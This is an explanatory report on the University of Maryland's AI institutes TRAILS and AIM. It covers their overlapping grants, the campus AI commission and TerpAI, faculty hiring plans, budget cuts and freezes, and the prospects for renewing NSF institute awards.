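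TRAILS also works with university students. Its Student Leadership Council holds sessions where graduate students from the partner universities present research. An August 2026 grant pays for Morgan State and UMD researchers to develop a four-course certificate in responsible AI for public health. The certificate resembles AIM's work on courses, but the project is also a study of whether helping to design a curriculum teaches students more about AI and changes how much they trust it.

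### Where the division blurs

Some projects could belong to only one institute. A George Washington professor cannot lead an AIM project, and a UMD chemist who wants to use AI to design food packaging has no case for a TRAILS grant. Because AIM is part of one university, it can also be represented on a degree's steering committee. That would be awkward for TRAILS, a partnership of four universities with their own programmes, such as the AI major Morgan State launched in 2026.

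The division between TRAILS and AIM is much less clear when UMD researchers study trust, fairness or the law. In 2025 AIM funded Lauren Rhue of UMD to measure how far AI-generated text must differ from a copyrighted work to count as fair use. Two months later TRAILS funded researchers at Cornell and George Washington to test how potential jurors judge similarity in AI copyright cases. The projects could complement each other, since Rhue's measure would be more useful in court if it matched what jurors perceive.

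Julia Mendelsohn of UMD has received funding from both institutes for closely related work. AIM paid for her to study how people describe AI on social media and how those descriptions affect attitudes. TRAILS later funded her and Charlotte Vaughn, also of UMD, to find signs of trust in people's answers to open survey questions. Furong Huang and Tamara Clegg have also won grants from both institutes. AIM's 2026 round included a project by Aneesh Rai on reducing overreliance on AI (Coles, 2026, *AIM Seed Grants Support 11 AI Research Projects*). Overreliance is close to what TRAILS calls overtrust.

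TRAILS has funded several teams made up entirely of UMD researchers, so having a partner from another university does not distinguish the two programmes either. Such a team may choose between them on practical grounds. TRAILS has offered larger grants than AIM since 2026. AIM lets a professor apply alone for a few thousand dollars, but it bars recent winners from applying again, which gives them a reason to try TRAILS.

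The institutes share people in teaching. Daniel Greene, who won a TRAILS grant in 2025 to study public contests for finding flaws in AI, is due to teach "Designing Fair Systems", which both new degrees require.

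## The university's AI plans, hiring and money

TRAILS and AIM study and teach AI. They don't decide how the University of Maryland uses it in its offices and classrooms, which is mainly up to the university's leaders and its Division of Information Technology. The university's AI website lists its "Guidelines for Use" separately from research and academic programmes.

### The President's Commission on AI

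In a speech to the University Senate in the autumn of 2023, Pines announced a commission on the university's own use of AI. The Diamondback reported that it would examine how AI could help with teaching, student recruitment and enrolment, among other things. Pines chose Jen Golbeck, a professor of information science, and Axel Persaud, an assistant vice president in the information technology division, to lead it.

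According to Lu (2024), in *President's Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, the commission's task was to make recommendations on the responsible development, deployment and ethical use of AI "within the university community". Its members came from academic disciplines, administrative units and the senate.

UMD's leaders shared the commission's final report in a letter to faculty and staff (University of Maryland, 2025). The commission recommended a council to keep the university's use of AI ethical, transparent and respectful of privacy. It also recommended an "AI accelerator" to help people and offices explore the technology, and a repository of AI tools for the campus.

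According to the letter, UMD was starting to "consider and implement many of their recommendations", which is not a commitment to adopt all three. Its progress since then is unclear. In September 2026 the home page of its AI website mentioned neither a council nor an accelerator, but the university may have set them up under other names or without publicity.

### TerpAI and the campus guidelines

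When the letter went out in January 2025, UMD had guidelines on generative AI and a chatbot called TerpAI ready. A working group from several departments had written the guidelines, which UMD expects all faculty, staff and students to follow. UMD owns TerpAI, which runs on OpenAI's technology. Faculty and staff could use it immediately, and students got access at the start of the spring semester.

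UMD's leaders wanted people to use approved tools like TerpAI instead of public chatbots because of privacy and security. They wrote that TerpAI never shares users' data outside the university. They did not explain how this is possible for a system "powered by OpenAI", though a private installation could allow it. They also warned that TerpAI, like other generative AI, has "inherent risks".

UMD launched TerpAI on the day it released the commission's final report, so that report cannot have prompted it. TerpAI still comes closest to being a result of the commission's third recommendation, because it is one of several AI services from the information technology division.

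Neither TRAILS nor AIM appears to have a formal part in any of this. AIM did not exist when Pines created the commission, and the January letter gives neither institute a role in the guidelines, TerpAI or the next steps. The commission's web page links to the Values-Centered AI initiative as a related resource, but not to TRAILS or AIM. Individual members of both institutes may still have served on the commission or advised it. UMD could probably use their help, because it now has to turn general principles into everyday decisions, and TRAILS is paying researchers to study how local governments do that.

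### Forty posts and $100 million

In November 2024, UMD announced that it would hire 40 faculty members to support AIM, one of the largest faculty expansions in its history. The university and its "philanthropic and industry partners" also planned to invest more than $100 million in the institute over ten years, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Hiring 40 Faculty Members for AI Institute* (2024). New faculty could come from any field but needed a strong research interest in one of AIM's four areas.

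AIM's web page *UMD is Shaping the Future of Artificial Intelligence* advertises 30 of the 40 posts, all for professors who have tenure (a permanent appointment) or can earn it. The other 10 are for "professional track" faculty, who are outside the tenure system, according to the University of Maryland's job advertisement *AIM Associate Professor/Professor (Open Rank Joint Appointment)*.

The 10 are lecturers. The University of Maryland's *Lecturer/Senior Lecturer* describes two versions of the job. Some lecturers will mainly teach AI courses, while others will also build relationships with companies, community organisations and other groups outside the university.

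The $100 million is only planned, and UMD did not say who the partners were, how much each party would give or what the money would cover. It averages about $10 million a year. A copy of the lecturer advertisement gives a salary range of $85,500 to $178,000, so 40 people on such salaries would cost between $3.4 million and $7.1 million a year before benefits. Some professors would probably earn more. If the $100 million includes salaries, they could take up most of it and leave little for research grants or computers.

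### How joint appointments work

AIM core faculty have joint appointments in AIM and an academic department. A philosopher hired through AIM, for example, is a member of the philosophy department but also teaches on AIM's degree programmes and is supposed to be one of the campus's "AI leaders". This gives AIM specialists from many fields without having to set up a department in each.

In joint appointments at American universities, the department usually has the main say over tenure, and the department and institute agree on how to share the professor's time and salary. UMD's announcements do not give the terms for AIM. These terms matter most to assistant professors, who normally still have to earn tenure. They may have to satisfy colleagues in a traditional discipline while doing the interdisciplinary work AIM hired them for.

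### The first core faculty

UMD introduced the first five core faculty in February 2026:

| Name | Department | Rank | Start | Previous post | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilaria Canavotto | Philosophy | Assistant professor | Fall 2025 | Postdoctoral researcher, UMD | Logic, AI and law |
| Yulin Hswen | Epidemiology and Biostatistics | Associate professor | January 2026 | University of California, San Francisco | Public health, using social media and search data |
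| Yu Gan | Bioengineering | Associate professor | Summer 2026 | Stevens Institute of Technology | AI for medical images |
| Ritwik Gupta | Computer Science | Assistant professor | Summer 2026 | Postdoctoral researcher, University of California, Berkeley | Computer vision for climate science, disaster relief and security |
| Swati Srivastava | Government and Politics | Associate professor | Summer 2026 | Purdue University | The political power of technology companies |

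The five departments are in five different colleges, so AIM has kept its promise to hire widely. Only Gupta joined computer science, though Gan also builds AI systems. Canavotto had worked at UMD since 2021, so only the other four hires came from outside the university.

UMD does not appear to have announced any more core faculty since February 2026, so the confirmed total is five of the 30 professors and none of the 10 lecturers. The real number could be higher, because universities do not always publicise a new lecturer or a professor who has yet to arrive. AIM's website still advertised 30 professorships in May 2026, three months after UMD had named five professors, so that figure is the size of the plan rather than the number of vacancies.

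UMD said it would hire the 40 "over the next several years" but set no annual targets. At five professors a year, AIM would fill the 30 posts in six years, which is slow but within the investment plan's ten years.

The University of Maryland (UMD) said it had "100-plus" AI experts in November 2024 and "more than 200" in February 2026. AIM's faculty grew much more slowly, and its five appointments account for almost none of the increase, so UMD was probably counting more of the people it already had.

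### The computing cluster

UMD also said in November 2024 that AIM "will include" a high-performance computing cluster, a group of linked machines that can train and run large AI models. In May 2026 AIM still listed the cluster among the things it "will coordinate", and UMD does not seem to have announced its size, cost or opening date.

Researchers with AIM money have had to use other machines in the meantime. The team studying human-like errors in language models, for example, runs the models on UMIACS computers. A shared cluster would probably help researchers in philosophy or public health more, because their departments are less likely to own such equipment.

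Budget rules may now make the AI cluster harder to buy. In early 2025 UMD set up a special committee to check whether it could afford new capital and infrastructure projects, The Banner reported. In April 2026 UMD limited capital spending to critical mechanical systems and projects needed to keep the university running, protect health and safety, or comply with the law. A new AI cluster does not obviously fit any of these categories, though a donor or company could still pay for it. UMD has not blamed the budget for the lack of news about the cluster.

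### The budget cuts

The University of Maryland told its campus on 27 April 2026 that the state had cut the university's regular funding by a combined $104 million, or more than 10%, over the 2025 to 2027 fiscal years. The state was still due to provide $871.9 million for 2027, but the university also faced higher energy costs and less federal research money.

UMD first restricted hiring in early 2025, when it paused the creation of new staff and faculty jobs, including adjunct posts, and required senior officials to review any plan to fill an existing one. In its April 2026 message, the university said it was freezing hiring for all staff positions and that "no new positions may be created" until at least 30 June. CBS News' *University of Maryland freezes hiring, plans to cut 150 jobs* gives the date as 30 July, but the message is the better source, and in it the university told offices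 to wait for the new fiscal year. Hiring could continue if it had reached the offer stage or if grants, gifts or other restricted outside funds paid for the whole post.

UMD expected to eliminate up to 150 positions through vacancies, retirements and layoffs. On 3 June it laid off 84 state-funded employees, according to the University of Maryland's *An update on actions in response to budget reductions* (2026). UMD projected that cuts in federal funding would cost it about $15 million in fiscal 2027 and that energy would cost about $18 million more. Its leaders said the layoffs completed the job cuts planned for the year, but they did not rule out more later. They gave no breakdown by department, so it is unclear whether anyone at AIM lost a job.

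### Whether AIM's posts were exempt

UMD never announced an exemption for AIM. The 2026 freeze on staff hiring did not cover AIM's professors and lecturers, because they count as faculty. The ban on creating positions is less clear, because it appears in the same sentence as the staff freeze without specifying whether it includes faculty. The freeze would have applied to AIM's administrative staff unless outside money fully funded their posts.

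The 2025 pause is a better test because it explicitly included new faculty jobs. Canavotto started that autumn and Hswen the following January, so the pause did not stop all hiring at AIM. UMD may have created their posts before the pause or made exceptions. The three people due to start in summer 2026 had appeared in a press release two months before the April freeze, so they were presumably past the offer stage.

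The cuts may have slowed AIM's later hiring, but there is no direct evidence that they did. Searches for professors often take most of a year, and UMD had always planned to spread the 40 appointments over several years. AIM still announced 11 research grants in June 2026, the month of the layoffs, although they were smaller than the previous year's.

### What each institute depends on

AIM has no end date, but it depends on decisions that UMD, donors and companies can change. UMD can delay a cluster or shrink a grant programme within a year, but its commitment to a tenured professor may last for decades. The new degrees also give AIM some protection, because UMD needs people to teach the students it has admitted. If money runs short, AIM is therefore more likely to lose research grants and unfilled posts than to close.

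A federal agreement funds TRAILS, and staff paid entirely from the grant were exempt from the 2026 hiring freeze. But the $20 million award ends on 31 May 2028, according to an estimate by the University of Maryland College of Information. Professors would keep their university jobs after that, but the staff, students and small grants that the partnership depends on would need other funding.

Federal cuts also affect AIM, though less directly. Research grants usually include a payment towards the university's overheads, such as buildings and administration, so fewer federal grants leave UMD with less money for other things, including AIM. UMD listed the loss of some of these payments among the causes of its budget problems.

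### Cuts and renewal at TRAILS

NSF does not appear to have cut the TRAILS award. HigherGov listed it as ongoing in September 2025, and in August 2026 TRAILS was still awarding grants and citing the full $20 million. The award still faces some political risk because its abstract describes a special focus on "historically marginalized and minoritized groups". The Trump administration has barred NSF from funding work that conflicts with its agenda, including research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, according to FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*.

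NSF has funded some AI institutes for a second term. In 2026 it renewed AI4OPT, which combines AI with mathematical optimisation, with $20 million through 2031 (Tang, 2026, *NSF Awards $20M to USC and Collaborators to Renew AI Institute*). It also gave $18.4 million through 2031 to AI-ALOE, which studies AI in adult education (Johnson, 2026, *$18.4M NSF Renewal Expands AI-ALOE's Mission*). It renewed a third institute, for AI and physics, for another five years and raised its funding from $4 million to $4.98 million a year (MIT News).

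By contrast, NSF declined in 2025 to renew its grant of roughly $20 million to AI2ES, a partnership of seven universities that worked on trustworthy AI for weather and climate. NSF gave no clear reason, but said further awards were possible if Congress provided the money. The director of AI2ES, Amy McGovern, told FedScoop that the decision "destroys AI2ES", because smaller grants to one or two researchers cannot keep so many universities working together. The partnership got an extra year to spend the rest of its original grant.

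Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), an article from a company that sells grant-writing software, describes renewal as a fresh competition in which outside experts review the proposal. An institute talks to its NSF programme officer in its fourth year and must apply by the end of October in its fifth, and NSF takes about six months to decide. TRAILS would therefore have to apply by the end of October 2027 and would hear around April 2028, perhaps a month before its money runs out. It may not be able to seek a new award instead, since Granted found no open competition for AI institutes in September 2026.

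Granted argues that the successful institutes had measurable results and a new problem to work on. AI4OPT, for instance, had more than 250 publications and 12 technology transfers. This is a plausible reading of a few press releases, but a good record is evidently not enough for renewal, though it may be necessary. AI2ES had results too. One of its seven universities alone had trained about 50 students, who gave more than 100 presentations.

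TRAILS could easily find a new problem for a second term. Its original plan focused on social media and autonomous systems, so it could now study the chatbots and AI agents that have spread since. Renewal might also change the balance among the four universities. When NSF renewed AI4OPT, the University of Southern California's share more than doubled to $5.6 million, although Georgia Tech still leads. George Washington, Morgan State and Cornell could each ask for a larger role in a second TRAILS award.
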